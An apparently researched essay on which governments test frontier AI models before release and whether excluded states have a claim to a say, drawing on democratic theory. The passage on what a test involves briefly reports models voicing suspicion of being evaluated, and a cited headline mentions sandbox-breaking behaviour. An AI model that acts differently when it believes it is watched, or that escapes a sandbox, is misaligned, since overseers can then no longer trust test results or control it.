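# Who Should Have a Say in Testing Frontier AI Models: Affected Interests, Digital Colonialism and the Replies

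## Who tests frontier AI models before release, and which governments are left out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and people in almost every country use them or are affected by how others use them. Since 2023, a few governments have examined some of these models before release. In this pre-deployment testing, an outside body looks for dangerous abilities in a model and weaknesses in its safeguards while the developer can still change the model or hold it back. The government bodies that do this work began as "AI safety institutes". Several have since changed their names, but the old term is still convenient for any government body that tests advanced AI models or develops methods for testing them.

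Nearly all of these governments are rich, and most of the world's governments have no part in the testing. Critics argue that states bearing the consequences of a model's release have a claim to a say in how it is tested. Some call the present arrangement digital colonialism, meaning that foreign powers and firms reproduce the wrongs of colonial rule by controlling digital technology. Defenders reply that testing requires expertise that few states have, that the existing testers are already accountable to someone, and that a voluntary deal between a government and a company does not amount to ruling over anyone. Much of this dispute depends on who gets to test which models and with whose permission, and this changed more than once during 2026.

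### What a test involves

The developer gives the institute access to a model before the public can use it. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse, for example, a request for help with a nerve agent. By testing the model with and without them, the institute can learn how hard they are to get around and what an attacker could do once past them. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily worked with the British and American institutes in 2025 to evaluate and strengthen safeguards. American tests can also run in classified settings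 and include experts from other parts of the government.

Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, sort the tests into four kinds. Automated assessments run a model through large sets of tasks to map its abilities. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to elicit harmful behaviour from the model. Human uplift studies measure how much more people, including those who mean harm, can do with the model than without it. Agent evaluations examine systems that carry out a chain of steps without a human directing each one.

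Testers look mostly for threats to national security. When the US government reorganised its institute in June 2025, it told the new centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported. Britain's AI Security Institute describes its evaluations as spanning "security-critical domains" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, and Kore and Dhawan report that its remit stopped covering bias and freedom of speech at the same time. These priorities would offer little to a government mainly worried about discrimination by automated lending, or about a model's mistakes in a language few engineers speak.

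A bad test result has few automatic consequences. The institutes generally have no regulatory power, as Kore and Dhawan note, and they do not certify any model as safe. The European Union is a partial exception, since its AI safety unit sits inside the office that implements the EU's AI Act. After a bad result, a developer may repair the fault, add filters, delay or narrow the release, or go ahead anyway. NIST describes the intended effect as "voluntary product improvements". In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Britain's AI minister similarly said the aim was to work with developers so that they find and fix vulnerabilities before a system comes into wide use. Governments do have other powers. The United States restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 over safety concerns, and lifted the limits on one of them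 after the company added filters, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. But it did so under export law, and a testing agreement confers no such power.

A model that passes a test may still behave differently in use. Kore and Dhawan relay a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a test of one version may reveal little about the next. Models also seem to notice when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its November 2026 releases voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any of its other recent models. Anthropic conceded that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

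### The American and British agreements

Britain was first, setting up a taskforce in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, obtained promises of early access from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The United States announced its own institute that November. The British and American bodies later jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute dates the test to November 2024.

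The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Five developers have voluntary agreements with it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. As of May 2026, the centre had no permanent legal standing, and NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

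The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the American centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had carried a report that three senior officials would move there. The US government's current testing rules are hard to inspect from outside or inside. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that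 the White House had still not released the text in September. The companies' safety pact with the president, signed that month, rests on what he called "tremendous self-policing".

According to MeriTalk, the American centre's tasks include representing US interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The body that tests models on behalf of the American public is therefore also instructed to resist some of the ways other states might try to control them. This makes it awkward to present the centre as a tester for the whole world, though it doesn't show that its tests are biased.

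The British institute also works by voluntary agreement. Microsoft became a partner in May 2026, on terms similar to its American deal, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Outsiders cannot give a full list of what the institute has tested. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had given it their latest models, the minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was among "only a handful of organisations" to have had two new Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

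That access was interrupted in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an American official's reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and had said that no organisation outside the United States could use it. On 12 October the British government announced that it had access again, after what NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described as a reversal in Washington. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the models then being examined included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By November the institute was again testing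 Anthropic's models before release, alongside two private evaluators, METR and Frontier Design.

In late 2026, two governments, the United States and Britain, test models under standing agreements with the main American developers, and Britain can do so only as long as the United States allows it. Britain has the best-funded institute of its kind but no major AI developer of its own. When reporters pressed the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on how long the restored access would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

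### The Network and the governments outside it

These two institutes belong to a wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. Published counts of its membership vary, so official statements are the best guide. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (December 2025) and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) list the same ten members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, France, the European Union as a body, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya.

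Kenya is the only African member, and the only one outside the high-income group. No Latin American government is a member, and neither is India or China. The Network covers 35 of the 193 UN member states if one counts the EU's 27 members separately. Some of the absent governments have tried to build their own institutes, including India and Brazil, which Kore and Dhawan place in a "second wave" of countries doing so.

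The Network exists to compare evaluation methods. At its meeting in Seoul in July 2026, it completed its first guidance document, which covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Neither official statement contains anything about members gaining access to unreleased models. A government gets that access through its own agreement with a developer. For the argument about a say, an excluded state is therefore one whose government has no arrangement for testing frontier models before release, even if it belongs to the Network.

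### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

The events that did most to raise the question of access for other governments began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic worried that the model would help attackers as readily as defenders. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it therefore gave the model to chosen organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems first.

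The eleven named launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were American. Over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Business Standard puts the first group at roughly 50, most of them in the United States, and reports that banks, regulators and governments elsewhere soon asked for access, or at least for briefings on what the model had found. They had some reason to ask, since by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

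On 2 June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose partners for which "a successful attack on their codebase could be catastrophic". For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, though it did not present that figure as a threshold for entry. Each new partner also had to meet the company's security requirements.

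Anthropic did not publish a list of countries. Business Standard, citing a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, names fourteen as new: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. This list, which may be incomplete, includes no African or Latin American country, and India is the only country on it that is not high-income.

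The stated rule could produce much the same list without any preference for rich countries, because it favours organisations whose software very many people depend on, and the firms that make such software cluster in wealthy economies. Anthropic also pointed out that most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own, so a repair made in Seoul or Frankfurt may protect a hospital in Accra. But a rule based on the number of people affected could rank a national electricity company serving eight million people low, even if an attack on it would be catastrophic for all of them. The April announcement also gave a second purpose, that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", which would favour allies whatever the size of their codebases. The published facts do not show how much each consideration weighed.

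Anthropic has since moved from selecting participants by invitation towards taking applications. In October 2026 it opened a programme with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. The following month it offered a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to organisations in the United States and abroad.

### Access for defence and access for testing

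A Glasswing partner uses a finished model to examine its own software and repairs the problems the model finds. In pre-deployment testing, the institute examines the model itself to learn how dangerous it is, often with the safeguards off, and reports its findings to a developer who has yet to decide on release. Commentary on Mythos often treats the whole episode as a matter of who was allowed to test the model, but mostly it did not involve testing of this kind.

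Governments have received Mythos both as testers and as defenders. The British institute had it before release as a tester. The Japanese government received it in June as a defender, and its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that Japan was "very grateful" for a means of readying its financial sector against threats, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. That arrangement gave Tokyo no influence over what Anthropic tested for or what it released. India is among the fourteen countries too, but this doesn't establish whether Indian officials can examine a frontier model before the public gets it. The two roles can overlap, since a defender who works with a model for weeks learns a good deal about it, and Anthropic named safety testers among the groups it meant to favour in later expansions. Still, a state shut out of Glasswing can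 complain that its banks are more exposed than other countries' banks, whereas the complaint about being shut out of testing concerns who judges the risks a state will have to live with.

### Forms that a say can take

"A say" means any form of influence over testing. The possible forms differ greatly in what they would give an excluded state and in the burdens they would place on everyone else.

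- Receiving results is the weakest. The state learns what the tests found, perhaps in confidence, early enough to warn its banks and hospitals. An agreement of May 2026 between the British and Australian institutes to share research findings, which the AI Security Institute announced, is a modest step of this sort.
- In consultation, the testers or the developer ask for a state's view before they act and remain free to disregard it. Anthropic credits conversations with governments for some of the shape of its June expansion, though that concerned defensive access.
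- A state that helps set the questions has a share of design authority, the power to decide what a test measures, which harms count and how to score the results. The Network's guidance gives its members a diluted version of this. It advises outside evaluators and binds nobody.
- Running tests takes infrastructure authority as well: power over the computing, data, funding and model access on which a test depends. Britain controls most of these and, as September showed, does not control the last.
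- With a vote, a state takes part in a joint decision, on the testing programme or on the release itself, and accepts that it may lose. The existing agreements have no place for one, because each runs between a single government and a single company.
- A veto lets one state stop a release alone. The nearest case is American: after the June order Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide, as iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported.

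These kinds of say can't be neatly ranked. Britain runs tests but has no power to block a release, while a state with a vote might have no laboratory. The scope of a government's say also matters, since it could help choose the questions in a test but have no say in what happens when a model fails it. The resources required also differ widely. Sharing a summary of results takes a secure channel and some trust, whereas the British institute spends about $80 million a year, according to the Associated Press.

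An argument for one form of involvement in testing may not support another, and an objection to one may not apply to another. If people are entitled to know about dangers they face, that supports giving their governments the test results but barely supports giving those governments a veto. A shortage of engineers makes it much harder for a government to run tests, but hardly affects its ability to read a report.

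## The principle that those affected by a decision should have a say in it

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, wherever they live and whatever their citizenship. Theories of democracy usually start instead with a fixed group, the citizens of a state, and describe how that group should govern itself. The case for giving excluded states a say in testing rests on the all-affected principle.

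The idea goes back at least to a rule of private law in the Codex, the collection of imperial laws that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century. The rule holds that what touches all similarly needs the approval of all. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) note that many credit the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have "the right to participate in that government". Requiring everyone's approval would give each person a veto, whereas Dahl asks only for participation. The Roman rule also covers only people whom a matter touches "similarly". Dahl dropped that condition, and much of the later trouble with the principle comes from decisions that affect people very differently.

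Dahl thought that giving a say to those affected by a decision was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he began to doubt it almost immediately. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly. Dahl saw both wisdom and absurdity in this.

Applied to testing, the principle gives a short argument:

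1. People whose interests a decision affects have a claim to a say in it.
2. Decisions made in testing frontier models affect people in excluded states.
3. So people in excluded states have a claim to a say in those decisions.

The second premise needs evidence about actual effects, and a government that wants to exercise the claim must also show that it can speak for its people. But if the first premise is false, the argument fails even if both of these requirements are met.

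Dahl's wording is also slightly too narrow, since it covers only governments. In a pre-deployment test, an institute decides what to look for and a company decides what to do about the results. Several contributors to Fung and Gray's volume extend the principle to companies, charities and individuals, and the argument needs this wider version to cover the decision to release a model. Fung and Gray's opening example is also a private decision. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The state government doesn't care and the federal government hardly notices, while the weather improves in some countries and gets worse in others. The people whose storms get worse have no vote in Texas, and nobody there has consulted them.

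### Who counts as affected

The philosopher Robert Goodin, one of the principle's best-known defenders, also raised its best-known difficulty. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), he pointed out that the people a decision affects often depend on which way the decision goes. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015), a critique of the principle, gives a simple case in which one option would change only A's situation and the other would change only B's. If actual effects are what count, A alone should decide if the first option wins and B alone should decide if the second does, so nobody can tell who should take part until the decision is over.

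This would happen all the time in testing. Suppose an institute can run only one more study before a release. It could test whether the model can attack power station control systems or whether it gives dangerous medical advice in Amharic. If the institute chooses the power stations, Amharic speakers are in the same position as if it had done no further study. They therefore count as unaffected by the choice, even though the institute passed over the study that concerned them.

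The obvious repair is to count everyone whom any of the options would affect. Goodin goes further, because whoever draws up the options could still exclude people by leaving their concerns off the list. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) restates his preferred version, which includes everyone who will probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". Because the institutes concentrate on national security, a study of medical advice in Amharic may never have been on anyone's list, but Amharic speakers still have a claim to a say under Goodin's version.

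The repair removes the circularity, but it gives almost everyone a possible interest in almost every decision, because any dollar or hour that goes to one purpose could have gone to another. Goodin accepts this result. He wrote in 2007 that, in principle, we should "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in ...". He grants that this is wildly impractical and suggests looking for the feasible arrangements that come closest to it.

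### A principle that includes the whole world

Lagerspetz thinks that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose. Theorists took up the principle to decide where to draw the boundaries of a voting public, but on Goodin's reading there would ideally be no boundaries.

One reply is that an ideal can be sound even if nobody can apply it directly. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, separates normative ideals from decision methods, and compares the principle to utilitarianism, which can justify everyday rules without anyone calculating total happiness. Lagerspetz answers that utilitarians have a single quantity for judging which of two rules comes closer to the ideal, while the all-affected principle has no such measure. If the whole world cannot make a decision, it doesn't follow that the next largest group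 should make it, because whatever ruled out the whole world may rule out that group too.

His point applies to proposals to widen testing by stages. Suppose that the American and British institutes began to decide jointly with the other eight members of the Network. More people would have a say, but seven of those eight members are rich and have much the same worries as the first two. A testing agenda that ten governments have agreed on may also be harder for an outsider to change than one set by two. Whether the move brings the world closer to the ideal therefore depends on whose interests were going unheard, not just on how many members decide.

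Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, responds differently, by narrowing which effects count. He argues that the principle protects people's interests in self-development and self-determination, meaning roughly their chance to develop their abilities and their chance to govern their lives, alone and with others. Food, shelter, education and security greatly affect both interests, but failing to get a seat at a new film does not. The more a decision could damage these interests, the stronger a person's claim to be included. People can be included through a vote, but also through public argument, protest, legal standing or representation by advocacy groups. This avoids the absurd conclusion that everyone in the world should vote on everything, which came from assuming that every effect, however small, earns the same vote.

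Limiting the principle to essential interests, as Warren does, removes most of the absurdity. Brazil has a claim if a model could help someone shut down its hospitals, but not if a chatbot writes dull poetry in Portuguese. The principle is still very broad. American interest rates can decide whether people in poor countries keep their jobs, which is an essential interest on any reasonable list. Anyone who uses Warren's version to claim a say in testing must therefore accept that foreigners have some claim to a say in American monetary policy, or find a relevant difference. Accepting it seems better. The conclusion sounds strange mainly because "a say" suggests a Bolivian vote at the Federal Reserve, and it is much less strange for a central bank to listen to the countries its decisions may impoverish.

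Including too many people can also do harm. Goodin disagrees, arguing that people with no stake in a question will vote at random, so their votes will cancel out and leave the result to those who have one. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand people with a stake and a million without, and objects that real people vote on trivial interests, prejudices and a wish to run other people's lives. Goodin's argument is shaky even if the million do vote at random, because their votes won't cancel out exactly. The gap between the two sides will often be around a thousand votes, so the thousand people with a stake would be outvoted about one time in six even if they all agreed.

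A state with little at stake in a particular test might still support it to delay a rival's product, or oppose it as a favour to an ally, so its vote wouldn't be random. If having a say involves voting, there needs to be some rule about who can vote on what. It matters much less who else has a say when that means receiving a report.

### Unequal stakes and equal votes

If people have a claim to a say because a decision affects their interests, those with far more at stake seem to have a claim to a greater say. David Miller, a political theorist whom Lagerspetz quotes, concludes that each person's influence should match how much the outcome will affect them. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that equal power is disrespectful where stakes are plainly unequal, since "greater stakes will be buried under lesser stakes". Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle,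 and the Weighting of Votes*, agree, and give an example in which three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person, who favours it, and very little to the other two, who are mildly against it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everybody loses the vote they care about most. If votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass.

It is hard to say what counts as a stake in a decision. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, releasing a model carries some risk of attacks on payment systems in two countries. The host, where the developer is based, has 300 million people with incomes of $60,000, each with a 1% chance of losing $300. The importer, which uses the model, has 50 million people with incomes of $2,000, each with a 5% chance of losing $100.

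The host's expected loss is 300 million × 0.01 × $300, or $900 million. The importer's is 50 million × 0.05 × $100, or $250 million. The host therefore bears 78% of the expected loss in dollars. For a single person, though, the expected loss is $3 in the host and $5 in the importer. That is 0.005% of a year's income in the first case and 0.25% in the second, which is 50 times as much. Each way of measuring stakes divides influence between the two countries differently:

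| Basis for dividing influence | Host | Importer |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | 86% | 14% |
| Expected loss in dollars | 78% | 22% |
| Expected number of people who lose money | 55% | 45% |
| One vote per country | 50% | 50% |
| Expected loss as a share of income, added up over everyone | 11% | 89% |

The principle alone doesn't determine which of these rows to use, but there is good reason to reject the dollar measure. Angell and Huseby say that the amount of money at stake has no necessary connection with the strength of the interest, and think that a poor community about to lose a site important to its way of life may well have a stronger interest than a billionaire with a large investment. In the example, a host citizen's $300 loss is less than two days' income, while an importer citizen's $100 loss is more than two weeks' income. A smaller adjustment than measuring losses as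 shares of income would also favour the importer. Its total stake exceeds the host's if a dollar matters more than 3.6 times as much to someone living on $2,000 as to someone living on $60,000, and few people would put the difference that low.

Weighting by wealth also has an ugly history, which Lagerspetz recounts. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, a voter could once have from 1 to 100 votes, depending on how much tax he paid. Prussia sorted its voters into three classes by tax, which let the richest 13 to 20 per cent of adult men dominate its politics. Defenders of these systems said that people with more property had more at stake. Lagerspetz calls them instruments of class domination, but notes that the reasoning was at least consistent. If stakes in AI testing were measured by the value of the assets at risk, the same reasoning would favour the countries that already do the testing.

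Brighouse and Fleurbaey guard against this by defining stakes in terms of social justice, so that a person's votes count for more the further they fall short of what justice would give them. Angell and Huseby think this measures something other than a person's stake in the decision. Someone whose life plans depend on the decision could be assigned a smaller stake than someone it barely affects who happens to be slightly worse off than they should be. Under Angell and Huseby's own rule, a person's say depends only on how much the decision affects them. The importer would therefore get a larger say because its people have more to lose from this release, while a poor country whose people faced no risk from it would get no say.

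Any version of weighting has a more practical problem, which is especially bad in testing. Lagerspetz observes that weighted votes require agreement on what the issues are, whose interests they affect, how large the effects will be and how to balance them fairly, and that politics is largely a dispute about these things. Nobody knows how large the effects will be before a test, since the test is meant to find out. Whoever estimated the risk would therefore in effect decide how the votes were divided. If the risk in the importer turned out to be 1% instead of 5%, the importer's share of the expected dollar loss would fall from 22% to about 5%, and its share by income from 89% to about 63%.

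Under Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca's scheme, everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them, so no official has to measure anybody's stakes. In AI testing, a country could use all of its voting power on decisions about studies of attacks on banks. The scheme also takes account of the power that people already have through their own state. Angell and Huseby find this unfair. A French citizen and a Swedish citizen who each fall in love with an Australian would get different weights in Australian decisions, only because France is more powerful. The same feature appeals to excluded states, since the host's citizens already elect the government that runs the testing institute.

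Warren would keep votes equal and give people with more at stake more influence in other ways. He argues that citizens treat the equal vote as public recognition of their equal worth, and would see unequal votes as a ranking of people. But nobody objects when parents have more influence than their neighbours over the local school through a parent-teacher association. The equivalent in testing would be to give countries with more to lose more time with the testers, or more room to propose questions, without counting votes. This approach can work with much rougher estimates. The figures in the table are far too fragile to set voting shares, but they are good enough to show that a programme with no questions about the importer's payment systems probably has the wrong priorities.

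### Being heard and sharing in the decision

Some philosophers accept that a decision's effects on people matter morally but deny that this gives those people any share in making it. On this view, the decider has to take their interests into account, and anyone who does so properly has wronged nobody. Robert Nozick's example, which Warren discusses, is a woman with several suitors. Her choice will affect all of them deeply, but none of them gets a vote.

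Warren replies that her choice is an essential part of running her own life, so a vote for the suitors would violate the very interest the principle exists to protect. That answers Nozick, and it also shows why the example doesn't carry over to testing, since an institute's choice of tests and a company's release date are nothing like a choice of spouse. But the general worry still applies without the example. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, by Zoltan Miklosi, argues that arguments from the principle underspecify what is wrong with being affected. If a careless neighbour floods my cellar, the wrong is the flood. It would be odd to complain mainly that I had no vote on his plumbing, when I want him to fix his pipes and pay for the damage.

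Two contributors to Fung and Gray's volume take similar positions. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration, thinks that what the decisions should be matters more than who takes part in making them. Laura Valentini holds that decision-makers should take affected interests into account almost everywhere, but that this doesn't settle who gets to decide. She was living in Britain as a non-citizen at the time of the Brexit referendum, and believes she should have had some influence over it because she was contributing to the country's shared institutions. In her view, being affected by the result was not enough on its own.

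If this position were applied to testing, the American and British institutes would look for dangers to everyone, publish warnings and press developers for repairs, without giving anyone else a part in their decisions. But people who sincerely try to consider others' interests often get them wrong. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, also in the volume, describe the Gates Foundation's work in Botswana, where about $100 million went into treating AIDS. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but over the same period infant mortality grew and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics blame the foundation, saying its higher pay drew doctors and nurses away from ordinary care, though this causal claim is contested. People in Botswana's clinics were well placed to notice staff leaving, but they had little opportunity to influence the foundation's decisions.

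Similarly, a tester in London or Washington can care about Malawian hospitals without knowing which billing software they run or what happens to patients when that software fails for a day. Saunders-Hastings and Reich also argue that a foundation that decides what is good for other adults without asking them treats them as less than equals, even if it never makes a mistake.

Both arguments support asking people, but neither shows that they should get a vote. A foundation can learn from nurses and respect them without letting them vote on its grants. Lagerspetz reaches a similar conclusion. He rejects the all-affected principle as a basis for votes, but thinks that in most contexts a significant effect on someone's life creates a *prima facie* right to be heard, which holds unless something weightier defeats it. Depending on the context, this right can include being informed and consulted,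 complaining or appealing, and sometimes demanding that the decider think again. He says that a decision in Washington may affect him more than one in his native Finland. He thinks this gives him no right to take part in American politics, though it may give the American government a duty to take some account of his interests.

A defensible version of the first premise is roughly that people whose essential interests a decision may seriously affect have a claim to be heard before it is made, and that this claim grows with what they stand to lose. For testing, this supports giving excluded states the results and consulting them about the questions. It may also support letting them add a question of their own, since consultation achieves little if the agenda is already fixed. Giving them a vote or a veto would need a further argument, for example that the testers had ignored what these states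 said, or were exercising a kind of power that only a vote can make acceptable.

### The all-subjected principle and three countries

The all-subjected principle, which is meant to supply a basis for votes, gives a say only to people whom a decision binds or coerces. Lagerspetz finds it in the French Revolution, when Olympe de Gouges argued that women who could be sent to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, cites the philosopher Arash Abizadeh among those who base claims to a say on subjection to law. The principle appeals partly because it seems to keep electorates close to the size of existing states. This would answer a worry, which Warren's draft traces to David Miller, that the ties that make self-government possible weaken as a political community grows in number.

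The two principles lead to different results when applied to three countries. The host is home to the developer and the institute. The importer uses the model in its banks and schools. The bystander doesn't use the model, but its water company and tax office run old software that the model is very good at breaking into. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos found put every machine running that system at risk, whether or not its owner had heard of Anthropic.

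Under the all-affected principle, all three countries have a claim, and the bystander's may be the strongest for its size. The importer gets benefits such as faster clerks or cheaper tutoring in return for its risk, whereas the bystander gets only the risk and can't protect itself by stopping its use of the model.

Under the all-subjected principle, the host's citizens have a claim because they live under the host's laws and elect the government that funds the institute. The importer's people have at most a weak claim. If the host forbids foreign customers to pass the model on, it is giving those customers orders and threatening them with penalties, so they could ask for a say in that rule, but not in the choice of tests, which doesn't order them to do anything. The bystander has no claim, because the host's government hasn't told the bystander's water company to do anything.

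The arguments for extending the all-subjected principle to foreigners do not give the bystander's people a say in the institute's testing, because they all depend on a rule that the state enforces against outsiders. Abizadeh has argued that a state may not settle its border controls alone, because it enforces them against foreigners too. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, points out that states now write many laws to bind foreigners abroad, including laws against counterfeiting their currency and planning terrorism, so the all-subjected principle would also greatly enlarge the electorate. The host may well have a law under which it could prosecute a hacker in the bystander country. That would give the bystander's people a claim to a say in the law on hacking, but not in whether the institute looks for flaws in the software their water company runs.

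A defender of the all-subjected principle can accept this result. On this account, the bystander's complaint is about harm, and the bystander can demand protection, a warning or compensation without taking part in the host's decisions. This seems right for votes, since votes go with living under common rules, and the bystander and the host share none that would cover testing. It is much less convincing for every other kind of say. Lagerspetz mentions nuclear reactors as a standard example in this literature. A town just across the border from a reactor isn't subject to the neighbouring country's safety code, but most people would think it entitled to learn about the risks and comment on the plans before the reactor starts operating.

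Warren objects that the all-subjected principle is tidy but less relevant, because by definition it leaves out effects that now cross borders and reach people the law doesn't bind, as in the bystander country. Someone who wants to keep votes for those subjected to a decision can still give a hearing to those it only endangers. Under that arrangement, the host's citizens vote for the government that runs the testing, the importer's people help shape the rules that bind them, and both foreign countries have a right to know what the tests found and to say what else the testers should look for.

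### A say that is owed and a say that is useful

Many people who want poorer countries involved in AI governance argue for it on grounds other than what those countries are owed. Adan wrote *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* for the research organisation GovAI shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. She addressed policymakers in rich countries and took their preference for small meetings seriously, because small groups agree faster, only a few countries make the most capable systems, and rules that a few countries adopt often spread, as the EU's data protection law did.

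She countered with five reasons for including the Global South, four of which concern what rich countries would gain. AI capabilities spread, so a regime will eventually need the cooperation of many states. A single country that lets someone publish a tool for designing biological weapons could undo the work of the rest. Countries that take part early are more likely to stay committed. Countries left out may join a rival group, and China had recently announced an AI study group within BRICS, the bloc it forms with Brazil, Russia, India, South Africa and others. Some countries in the Global South also have expertise that rich countries lack, for instance from labelling the data that companies use to train their models. Only the fifth is the all-affected principle: AI systems from the leading countries will have effects everywhere, so it is ethically important to give other countries a say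 in how the rules are designed.

Adan cites two treaties as evidence on early exclusion, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. Rich countries drafted both largely among themselves, and Adan says both seem to have faltered because the countries left out distrusted them. The treaties are weak evidence, because exclusion was at most one of the anti-counterfeiting treaty's problems. The European Parliament itself voted that treaty down in 2012.

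The four practical reasons may all be sound and still favour different countries from the fifth. They favour countries that could wreck an agreement, strengthen a rival or contribute skilled people, so India and Brazil would come first. A small, poor state whose hospitals run on vulnerable software can do none of these things, so the practical reasons would leave it out, although its claim might be among the strongest under the all-affected principle. The practical reasons can also stop applying. If the rich countries found that they could contain a danger without anyone's help, they would no longer have a practical reason to consult others, but the people exposed to the danger would have the same claim as before.

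The difference also affects whether a country can object to being left out. A country whose only ground for attending is its usefulness has no complaint if the organisers decide that a smaller meeting would work better, since they are entitled to judge what is useful to them. A country with a claim to be heard can ask for reasons, and speed is a weak reason for excluding people whose savings or water supply are at risk. Speed can still justify excluding them in an emergency, when a warning has to go out within hours, but their claim remains, and the testers would owe those countries an account of what they did as soon as there was time.

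## Whether testing decisions affect people in excluded countries

The argument for a say depends on the factual premise that decisions made in testing frontier models affect people in excluded states. Establishing this requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the testers had chosen differently. Frontier models plainly affect people in most countries, since over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). But that doesn't establish the premise, because a model can hurt someone even if no decision about testing made a difference.

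Several of the African harms that writers cite fail this comparison. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, report that AI-altered audio clips spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, and that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray War. The election and the war both ended before Britain set up its taskforce in April 2023, so no institute's choice of tests could have affected either. They also describe accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles aimed at Ghana's presidential election. OpenAI banned those accounts, but it found them by monitoring a model already in use.

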